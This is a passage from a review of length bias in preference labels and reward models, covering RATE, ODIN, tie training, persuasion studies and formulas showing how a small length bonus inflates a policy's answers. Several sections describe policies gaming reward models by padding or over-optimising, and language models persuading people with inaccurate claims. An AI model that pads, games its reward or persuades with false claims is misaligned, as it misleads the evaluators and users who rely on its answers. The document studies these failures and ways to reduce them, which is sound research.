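Three of the judges favoured the padded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, and chose the complete answers 88% to 100% of the time. Claude leaned slightly against padding (−0.12), which could be due to chance with only 50 padded pairs, and chose the complete answers 96% of the time. The results for complete answers alone couldn't have distinguished Claude from the other three, because a judge would choose the complete answer whether it preferred length or quality.

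### Should detail count?

Wachsmuth and colleagues quote two arguments for putting the common good before personal pursuits. The first has 52 words and names Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as people who advanced the common good. The second has 34 words and mostly repeats that giving is better than receiving. Workers preferred the first and described it as more credible and better thought through. Its extra words include examples, but no explanation of what any of these people did.

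Theories of argument give some support to counting a longer text's examples in its favour. A cogent argument needs enough support for its conclusion, and a reasonable one should also answer enough of the likely objections, both of which take words. Gleize and colleagues accept that informativeness is a "valid and pervasive" factor in real arguments, although they built their dataset to keep it from deciding the choice. Even with sentences of similar length, their expert labellers gave the amount of supporting evidence or detail as one reason for their choices. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about legal work, where covering unusual cases and competing interpretations may be part of doing the job well.

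The case for treating any reward for length as bias is that anyone can add words without adding thought. Extra words also take time to read, so the shorter of two texts with the same content is usually better. If a long argument is good because it has three reasons, a judge can credit the reasons and ignore the word count. A preference for length would be harmless while authors had no reason to exploit it, but it would mislead judges once authors learned to pad their texts.

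These positions don't conflict over padding, because someone can defend detail without defending repetition. They differ on what to conclude when longer texts win and nobody has measured the content separately. The right amount of detail also depends on the task.

### What experts' ratings add

Experts can help if they recognise quality without being swayed by length. Wachsmuth and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure the rank correlations between workers' choices and experts' ratings. In its simplest form, τ here is the share of pairs in which experts rated the workers' choice higher, minus the share in which they rated it lower.

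For overall quality, τ was .65 on the 536 pairs where workers had cited more detail or better reasoning, and .64 on all 736 pairs. If τ is a simple average over pairs, it was about .6 on the other 200, so experts agreed with the workers about as often whether or not the workers had cited those reasons. If detail had misled the workers but not the experts, agreement should have been lower where workers cited it.

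Some less common reasons had higher figures, such as .94 when the losing argument was abusive. Wachsmuth and colleagues warn that τ tends to be higher for rare labels, so this doesn't show that abuse was a better guide to quality than detail.

Another study gives a reason to doubt the experts. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained models to predict the average of the three experts' scores, from 1 to 3, on 15 aspects of quality for 304 arguments. They tried eight types of text feature and always tested on a topic left out of training. For overall quality, a model using only length features was off by 0.36 points, compared with 0.37 for a model using all eight types and 0.45 for always predicting the average score.

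The length features included ratios, such as words per sentence, as well as counts of words and characters. This makes the model more flexible than a length baseline, so its success isn't due purely to how long the arguments were. Removing the length features from the full model left its error at 0.37, probably because other features carried much of the same information.

Wachsmuth and Werner acknowledge that quality "may require some words", but they still describe the result as length bias and say it calls the validity of the experts' scores into question. That goes beyond the evidence, because if better arguments tended to be longer, length would predict good judges' scores too.

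The individual aspects of quality give a hint in favour of this more generous reading:

| Aspect of quality | Error when predicting the average | Error with length features | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough premises to support the conclusion | 0.39 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Overall quality | 0.45 | 0.36 | 20% |
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.37 | 16% |
| Emotional appeal | 0.31 | 0.28 | 10% |
| Clarity | 0.40 | 0.38 | 5% |

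Length helped most in predicting the experts' ratings of whether an argument had enough premises, and least in predicting their ratings of clarity. Extra words should affect the first but not the second. If the experts had just been impressed by long arguments, length might have helped more evenly across the ratings. But the padded peer reviews at NeurIPS also gained most on coverage, so a bias towards length could produce the same pattern.

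### Rewriting a text twice

The NeurIPS trial padded ten reviews by hand, which would be slow for thousands of texts. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite the texts and tries to correct for that model's mistakes. It measures how an attribute, such as length or sentiment, affects the score a reward model gives a response.

A naive analysis would compare the average score of long responses with that of short ones. This measures a correlation, so it also picks up anything else that differs between long and short responses. Reber and colleagues instead want the average treatment effect, meaning the average change in score if only the attribute changed:

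effect of length = average of [R(long version) − R(short version)]

Here R is the reward model's score, and the two versions should differ only in length. A dataset normally contains only one of them. A language model can write the other, but it tends to correct typos and tidy the formatting even when told to change nothing else. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effects of length and tidying.

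The solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. For a response that starts out long:

estimate = R(shortened, then lengthened again) − R(shortened)

The language model has now rewritten both texts, so it should have fixed the typos in both. For a response that starts out short, the estimate is the score of the lengthened version minus the score of that version after it is shortened again. Averaging over all responses gives the overall effect.

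Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

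Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They ran a similar test for length, using a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Length should have little effect on its scores. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different mixtures, from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every long review was positive and every short one negative. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply with the mixture, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

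On real reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of length's effect were much smaller than the naive ones. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. This is good evidence that the correlation overstates the effect of length, but how far to trust the new estimates depends on two assumptions.

The method gives the right answer if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Fixing typos can plausibly meet the first condition, since the language model does it whether it is lengthening or shortening. Changes to content are less likely to meet it, because the model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, and these changes won't cancel out.

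The instruction for length was to make the answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else". In one example, the original answer lists smaller sizes among the advantages of solid-state drives. After both rewrites, it also explains that small drives are ideal for compact devices, which adds a little new information. The estimate for length therefore measures the effect of a language model making a text longer, which may combine padding with added content. Reber and colleagues recognise that the wording of an instruction partly determines which attribute the method measures.

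Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same method to build pairs that differed mainly in wordiness. The models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They also tested four other features, including jargon and vagueness. On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). People therefore didn't generally share the models' preferences on these controlled pairs, but the averages don't isolate the effect of length.

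Their sample pair for wordiness shows how difficult it is to keep content fixed. The short version says in 10 words that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version takes 41 words. Much of the extra length is pompous phrasing, but the wordy version also mentions jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol, and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. Someone who preferred it might want that information despite the prose.

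### Desirability and amount of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide a response's quality into two parts instead of trying to keep content fixed:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the chance that a judge will find a response acceptable, given qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness. It by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the response can't be predicted from the instruction.

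Hu and colleagues tested whether length affects a judge's preference directly or through the information an answer contains. They used 805 instructions, and GPT-4 wrote and judged the answers. Pasting three copies of an answer together tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled version won less than half the time against the original. In another comparison, detailed answers did better than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones did better than concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in the answer.

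However, three identical copies are an unusually obvious form of padding. A judge could reject them and still reward an answer that repeats its points in different words, as the evaluators at NeurIPS did. The experiment therefore shows only that GPT-4 doesn't reward every form of added length.

The division between desirability and information is also hard to disprove. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers full of broad, unrelated details, and these lost heavily despite containing about as much measured information as the originals. The researchers attribute the losses to lower desirability. That is reasonable, but it means desirability has to include whether the information is useful. Almost any informative answer that loses could be explained in the same way.

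They also collected human judgements. People compared GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its ordinary answers, then with reference answers from the same 200-word range:

| Answers tested | Win rate against ordinary answers | Win rate against answers of similar length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

With lengths roughly matched, the concise answers were 20 points below 50% instead of 39, and the detailed answers were 6 points above it instead of 12, so about half of each gap remained. The half that disappeared can't all be bias, because a reference answer limited to 200 words probably contains less information as well as fewer words. Hu and colleagues define quality to include that information.

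### Does more information change people's minds?

All of these studies measure which text somebody prefers or how highly they rate it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instead measured whether conversations changed people's opinions. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK took part, and those in the main condition talked with a language model meant to persuade them about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

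The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than facts. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was .76, but its interval was wide, from .05 to .99.

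The researchers' measure of "information density" is the total number of claims in a conversation, not the number per word. More claims usually take more words, so the result could partly reflect length.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to separating the two. It compared language models, which wrote about 294 words per message, with elite competitive debaters, who wrote 54. The models were more persuasive, even after the debaters had practised against them. But when the researchers limited the models to human-length messages at human speed, the models' 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

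The limit reduced the average number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Because it changed words, claims and speed together, which of them mattered can't be determined from the experiment alone. In a statistical model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This suggests that content matters more than length, but it is still a correlation.

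The follow-up also asked people to rate their conversation partner. Limiting the models lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment fell by only 6. So in this experiment, longer and more informative messages changed more opinions and also seemed better argued. In the experiment on smokers, though, the longer list of reasons looked better but persuaded less.

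Even the association with claims has more than one explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that more claims make it likelier that one will suit the listener, or that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last would be a shortcut much like choosing the longer text. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, so a shortcut might have made the models' effect less durable than that of the human persuaders. Five to ten months later, however, 14% of the models' original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. This is some evidence against the shortcut, though both effects had become small.

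More factual claims also don't guarantee a better argument, because the claims may be false. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the follow-up, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. A labeller who chooses the more detailed text may therefore be responding to its content and still pick the less accurate one.

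## What does a reward model learn from labels that favour length?

A reward model gives each text a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the labellers' choices. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the chosen text being preferred. It is 0.69 when the two texts score equally, 0.13 when the chosen text scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and a higher score for the chosen text reduces the loss equally whether it comes from better reasoning or from more words.

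### A bonus for the longer text

Suppose the longer text wins 60% of pairs, and a model knows only which text is longer. All it can do is add a fixed bonus b to the longer text's score. The average loss is then:

−0.6 log σ(b) − 0.4 log σ(−b)

The slope of this loss is σ(b) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(b) = 0.6. That gives b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

This bonus gives the longer text a 60% chance of being preferred, exactly as in the data. It improves the fit very little, lowering the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. More pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of the bonus more precise, but not smaller.

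A reward model that could recognise quality might not need a bonus for length, but in some data quality and length are too closely correlated to separate. In the legal comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the better document was almost always the longer one, and lawyers chose the better document in 66.9% of all the original pairs. A bonus of ln(0.669 / 0.331) ≈ 0.70 fits those labels about equally well whether the model gives it for length or for quality.

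### How a policy turns a small bonus into long answers

A policy's training favours anything that raises the reward model's score, and for a language model, adding words is usually easier than finding a better answer. The policy can also write longer texts than any in the preference data, so the reward model may keep raising the score for added length long after readers would have lost patience.

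Developers limit this with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their policy on this reward:

R = r − β log(p_policy / p_start)

Here p_policy and p_start are the probabilities of the text under the policy and the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

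The effect on length is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose each extra token adds k to the reward model's score, and the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Raising the mean length by Δ tokens, without changing the spread, adds kΔ to the average score and costs βΔ²/(2s²) in penalty. The difference between the two is greatest at:

Δ = k·s² / β

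With k = 0.002 per token, s = 100 tokens and β = 0.1, mean length rises by 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1 = 200 tokens:

| Rise in mean length | Added score | Penalty | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **200 tokens** | **0.40** | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| 300 tokens | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 400 tokens | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The preference for length behind this rise is weak. Two answers from the starting model differ by about 113 tokens on average, which adds 0.23 to the longer one's score. Labellers who applied the same bonus and were otherwise indifferent would choose the longer answer only about 56% of the time. Yet an answer from the trained policy is longer than one from the starting model about 92% of the time.

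Optimisation also widens the gap between strong and weak cues. Length makes the score vary by k × s among the starting model's answers, and the score gained from length is k²s²/β, which grows with the square of that variation. If accuracy is unrelated to length and makes the score vary half as much, then in this simple case length contributes four times as much of the gain as accuracy.

The calculation assumes that lengths are normally distributed, that the score rises at a constant rate with length, and that nothing else about the answers changes. It also assumes that training finds the best trade-off, but real training often stops before that and cuts answers off at a maximum length. Padding may also make an answer worse in ways that a good reward model penalises.

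### Summaries of equal length

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried to limit the effect of length in one of the first large projects of this kind. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, and kept only posts whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens.

The policies learned to write longer summaries anyway. OpenAI's post about the same project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models settled at the longest length allowed.

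The researchers therefore also compared summaries after controlling for length. This lowered people's preference for the policies' summaries over human-written ones by about 5 points, but people still preferred those from the largest policy about 65% of the time. Length explained only about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

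The other third may have been deserved. One post asks for advice about a first date at the beach. The poster's own summary has 21 words, and the policy's has 28. The policy's version usefully mentions that the date is tomorrow and that the pair will cycle there, but it also ends with an unnecessary "Thanks!". Of the four qualities that labellers rated separately, the policies improved most on coverage, and covering more of a post takes more words.

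Another test gives clearer evidence of a bias towards length. Labellers made small edits that improved summaries, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so for 82.8% of the edits, close to the 84.1% that a separate group of people preferred. But when the edit shortened the summary, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. So the reward model wasn't just reproducing its labellers' preference for length.

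Stiennon and colleagues also varied how hard they optimised against an earlier reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With much heavier optimisation, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until the two were negatively correlated. Length wasn't necessarily the cause, but the experiment shows how a reward model that is useful on ordinary texts can mislead on texts from a policy optimised against it.

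### How much of the gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the role of length at each stage of training, using three datasets labelled in different ways. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer after a prompt asking for a good response and the other after a prompt asking for a bad one, and the first was labelled as preferred without anyone comparing them.

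| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | .72 | .55 | .67 |
| Mean length before training the policy | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Mean length afterwards | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

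The length cue was strongest in RLCD, where it can't have come from labellers using length as a shortcut for judging quality. The model that generated the responses evidently wrote more when asked for a good answer, and the reward model learned from that difference in length.

The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same question, so they don't just reflect some questions needing longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the reward models as amplifying a mild imbalance in the labels into a strong correlation. But a win rate and a correlation measure different things. A reward model that scored answers only by adding a tiny bonus per token would have a correlation of 1. The .72 for WebGPT shows that the scores followed length closely, which could be because the length bonus was large or because the model had learned little else. Its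 accuracy of 61.5%, only six points above that of always choosing the longer answer, suggests that having learned little else was part of the reason.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges, measured how much the average reward in each group rose after training, and averaged those rises. On WebGPT, total reward rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 among answers of similar length, so 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers.

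The policy's answers on WebGPT and Stack were so much longer than before that few fell into the same length groups as the old ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. Length then accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD. The figure for Stack may be lower partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

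This method counts everything that comes with a longer answer as an effect of length, including useful content. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave a 29-word answer about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote about 175 words, adding that adults "remain upright while sleeping" and that falling out of bed could hurt. The extra words were mostly padding. But when asked which mixture a magnet could separate, the starting model incorrectly chose paper and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then added a long explanation.

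The stronger penalty also provides a rough test of the formula for mean length. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, which according to the formula should have cut the rise in length to a third. The rise shrank much more than that on WebGPT, from 130 tokens to 20, but did not shrink on RLCD, where it went from 35 tokens to 38. The formula helps explain why a small bonus can have a large effect, but it predicts the length of a real policy's answers poorly.

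Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with no reward model. The reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length L:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AI judges then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, which would win half the time against itself:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
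| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Policy trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Policy trained on length alone, with no drift penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward did no better than length alone. With 500 questions per dataset, chance can move a win rate by about 4 points either way, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little. The judges' verdicts give no sign that the models learned anything besides length, though, as on UKPConvArg1, a tie with length doesn't prove that they learned nothing else.

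The judges were language models, which may favour length, so the win rates don't show that people would have preferred the longer answers. But a preference for length can't explain all the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty rules out repetitive text, so the policy has to reach its target by being more descriptive. If so, even a reward that measures only length can teach a model to add content.

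They also tracked the reward models' scores during training. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together, which suggests that the models had trouble learning from them. When the scores clearly differed, the labels usually favoured the longer answer. When a model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always favoured the longer answer. Removing the length imbalance from the RLCD labels only lowered the correlation between length and score from .67 to .62, so the bias didn't depend on longer answers winning more often in those labels.

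A reward model needn't favour length, however. Singhal and colleagues trained another on labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores correlated with length at about −.3. A policy trained on it didn't write longer answers. Refusals are short and often harmless, so the model could learn from these labels to favour brevity.

### Recent labels and recent reward models

Newer preference data still contains the length cue, but its size depends on how researchers measure it. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that in MultiPref, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 58.7% of judgements. The longer answer won 73% of those, which corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99. This is more than twice the bonus in the 60% example, but it excludes pairs closer in length.

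The bonus hardly depended on how much longer an answer had to be to count as longer. It was 0.91 when the researchers set the threshold at 1.25 times the other answer's length, and 1.05 when they set it at three times. This fits the lawyers' choices in the study by Yang and colleagues, where the size of the length gap also seemed to matter little. If labellers mainly respond to which answer is longer, a reward model that adds a fixed amount per token will overstate the appeal of very long answers.

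Length is a weaker cue when every pair is counted. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the shorter response won 40.3% of the pairs in a collection called Human-155k, so the longer one won at most 59.7%, almost exactly the figure in the worked example. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that winning responses in its preference data were only slightly longer on average.

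Data selection can make labels favour shorter responses instead of longer ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* compares several methods of picking the most useful tenth of Human-155k. The shorter response won 80.6% of the pairs selected with TracIn, which estimates how much each example influences a model during training, compared with 39.9% of pairs selected at random. These figures don't show what a reward model trained on the selected pairs would learn.

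Fein and Lamparth's team tested what reward models had learned by varying length while keeping the answer to a maths problem correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a language model to write a correct solution averaging 171 words and an incorrect one averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

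| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It looked much better at maths when the correct solution was longer, but only because it favoured length. The four newer models were far more accurate on concise solutions and did worse on verbose ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for length. According to Wang and colleagues, developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million for the three Skywork models.

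A reader might reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one, but should prefer a correct solution of either length to a wrong one. The newer models' behaviour is therefore a bias rather than a reasonable preference for brevity. Part of the drop could also arise because a model told to triple the length of a solution may muddle some of the steps. The test covers only school mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

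On a broader benchmark, all five models still gave higher scores to longer responses overall. The rank correlation between reward and length was .61 for DeBERTa and .27 to .47 for the newer models. This is compatible with the maths result, because the benchmark mixes different questions and its longer responses may also be better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same question, the absolute correlation averaged only about .10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of .55 to .72 for answers to the same question, so the link seems to have weakened considerably, although the two teams used different questions and models.

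Newer reward models don't all penalise length, and at least one still strongly favours elaborate answers. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on an earlier Skywork dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The model picked the correct response 70.6% of the time when both responses had the same style. Its accuracy rose to 87.6% when the correct response was more elaborate and fell to 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the incorrect response was more elaborate. Some of this effect may come from formatting rather than length.

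### Why more labels don't remove the cue

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when training gives weight to a feature that shouldn't matter. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's loss has the same form as a reward model's. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, DPO also raised the mean length of answers on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 164.

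Moya and colleagues identify two routes by which a model can come to rely on length. The first, mean bias, operates when winning texts are longer on average. The second, correlation leakage, operates when differences in length go together with differences in quality. With a single measure of each, their solution reduces to:

weight on length ∝ (m_L − ρ·m_Q) / (1 − ρ²)

weight on quality ∝ (m_Q − ρ·m_L) / (1 − ρ²)

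Here m_L and m_Q are the winner's average lead in length and in quality. Length and quality are each scaled so that the average squared difference between two texts is 1, and ρ is the average product of the two differences. The solution holds when the differences in score are small and the score is a weighted sum of features.

Here are three invented datasets in which the winner's average lead in quality is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5:

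| Winner's average lead in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

In the middle row, winners are longer only because they are better, as they would be if labellers judged on quality alone. The two routes cancel out, so length gets no weight. In the top row, winners are longer than their quality explains, so the model rewards length as well as quality. In the bottom row, winners are not longer than losers even though longer texts tend to be better, so the model penalises length. This may be how curated data produces reward models that penalise verbose answers, though neither Moya and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested that explanation.

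The formula assumes the model can measure quality. If it can't, the terms for quality drop out and the weight on length is m_L, which is 0.15 in the middle row instead of zero. A weak reward model may therefore learn to favour length even from labellers who don't, because length is a proxy for the quality it fails to detect. DeBERTa's results fit this pattern, since the model did no better than guessing on solutions of similar length.

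More data doesn't help because m_L, m_Q and ρ are averages. Extra pairs from the same source make the estimates more precise but don't change the averages. Moya and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and found a similar pattern in a small neural network. When they reversed the link between the irrelevant features and quality, the network chose correctly only about 25% of the time, and training on more pairs didn't fix this.

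They also trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while five irrelevant features, including lobby size and building age, were only correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels similar to those in training. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers weakened this correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equal quality that differ only in the irrelevant features.

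A reward model's reliance on length does little harm as long as longer answers tend to be better. That may usually be true in the preference data, but training a policy against the reward model can break the link. A policy that has learned to pad produces longer answers that are no better, and the reward model still rewards their length.

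## Can the length cue be taken out of a reward model?

Researchers have tried to remove the length cue by changing the preference data, the reward model's design, the training objective or the finished reward model. Nearly all of these methods weaken the link between length and reward, but many also make the reward model worse at recognising good long answers. A policy trained on the corrected reward may also learn to exploit a different cue.

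### Changing the data

Balancing evens out how often longer and shorter texts win. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that balances each 10-token range of length differences separately. For example, if the winner is 11 to 20 tokens longer than the loser in 600 pairs and 11 to 20 tokens shorter in 400, dropping 200 of the 600 at random would balance that range.

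Balanced data can make a reward model penalise length. The formula from Moya and colleagues predicts this when longer texts tend to be better, and the results on WebGPT fit the prediction. Balancing changed the rank correlation between reward and length from .51 to −.11, and a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers 37% shorter than the starting model's. On RLCD, however, Singhal and colleagues found that balancing hardly lowered the correlation.

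Tie training, the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose, keeps the original pairs and adds ties, in which a coin flip decides which of two equally good texts counts as the winner. If m is the gap between their scores, the average loss on a tie is:

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest when m is zero, so training pulls the two scores together. The difference from balancing shows up in the earlier invented dataset where quality and length received equal weight:

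| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Balanced pairs | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Original pairs, plus one tie for each | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Original pairs, plus nine ties for each | 0.29 | 0.02 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that balancing changes only the winner's average lead in length and that lengths differ as much in the ties as in the original pairs. Ties shrink the weight on length towards zero, but balancing can push it past zero.

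Training on ties takes extra computation, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones are most useful. To make a tie, they change an irrelevant feature of a winning text, such as its length, while roughly preserving the content. A model trained on the original pairs then scores both versions. If the scores are already equal, the model learns nothing from the tie, so the researchers keep the ties with the largest gaps. Under their assumptions, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap, so a gap of 2 is about 76 times as useful as a gap of 0.2. In their experiments, ties chosen this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of random ones.

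The hard part of tie training is knowing that two texts are equally good. In a discussion of the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, one commenter points out that developers may have only an imperfect standard for judging this. The respondent accepts that tie training can't take a model beyond that standard, but expects it to weaken the model's reliance on cruder cues. If the people or programs making the ties mistake useful detail for padding, the reward model will learn to ignore that detail.

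### Giving length its own output

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model itself. A reward model normally ends in a layer that produces one number. Theirs produces two, Q for quality and L for length, and training fits the labels with their sum:

loss = −log σ[(Q + L)_chosen − (Q + L)_rejected] + |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

The correlation terms push the correlation with length towards zero for Q and towards a perfect correlation for L. A further term keeps the two outputs from using the same internal features. L should then capture whatever length can explain about the labels. After training, the researchers discard L and train the policy on Q alone.

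ODIN lowered Kendall's τ between reward and length from .42 to .01 on held-out conversations, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students also compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, and preferred the ones trained with ODIN.

The correlation overstates how much of the length cue was removed. Labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN's accuracy was 82.4% on those pairs and 45.4% on the rest, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. These figures imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, still more often than the labellers did. The correlation probably overstates the removal because it pools answers to different questions, which can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question.

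### The cost in accuracy, and an adaptive alternative

Bu and colleagues argue that both balancing and ODIN overcorrect, because people want long answers to some questions and short answers to others. They trained reward models on WebGPT and reported errors separately for pairs that the longer answer had won and pairs that the shorter one had won. The equal average in this table gives the two groups the same weight:

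| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer won | Errors, shorter answer won | Equal average accuracy | Policy's answers, compared with the starting model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% | 32% longer |
| Balanced | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% | 37% shorter |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% | 4% longer |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 15% longer |

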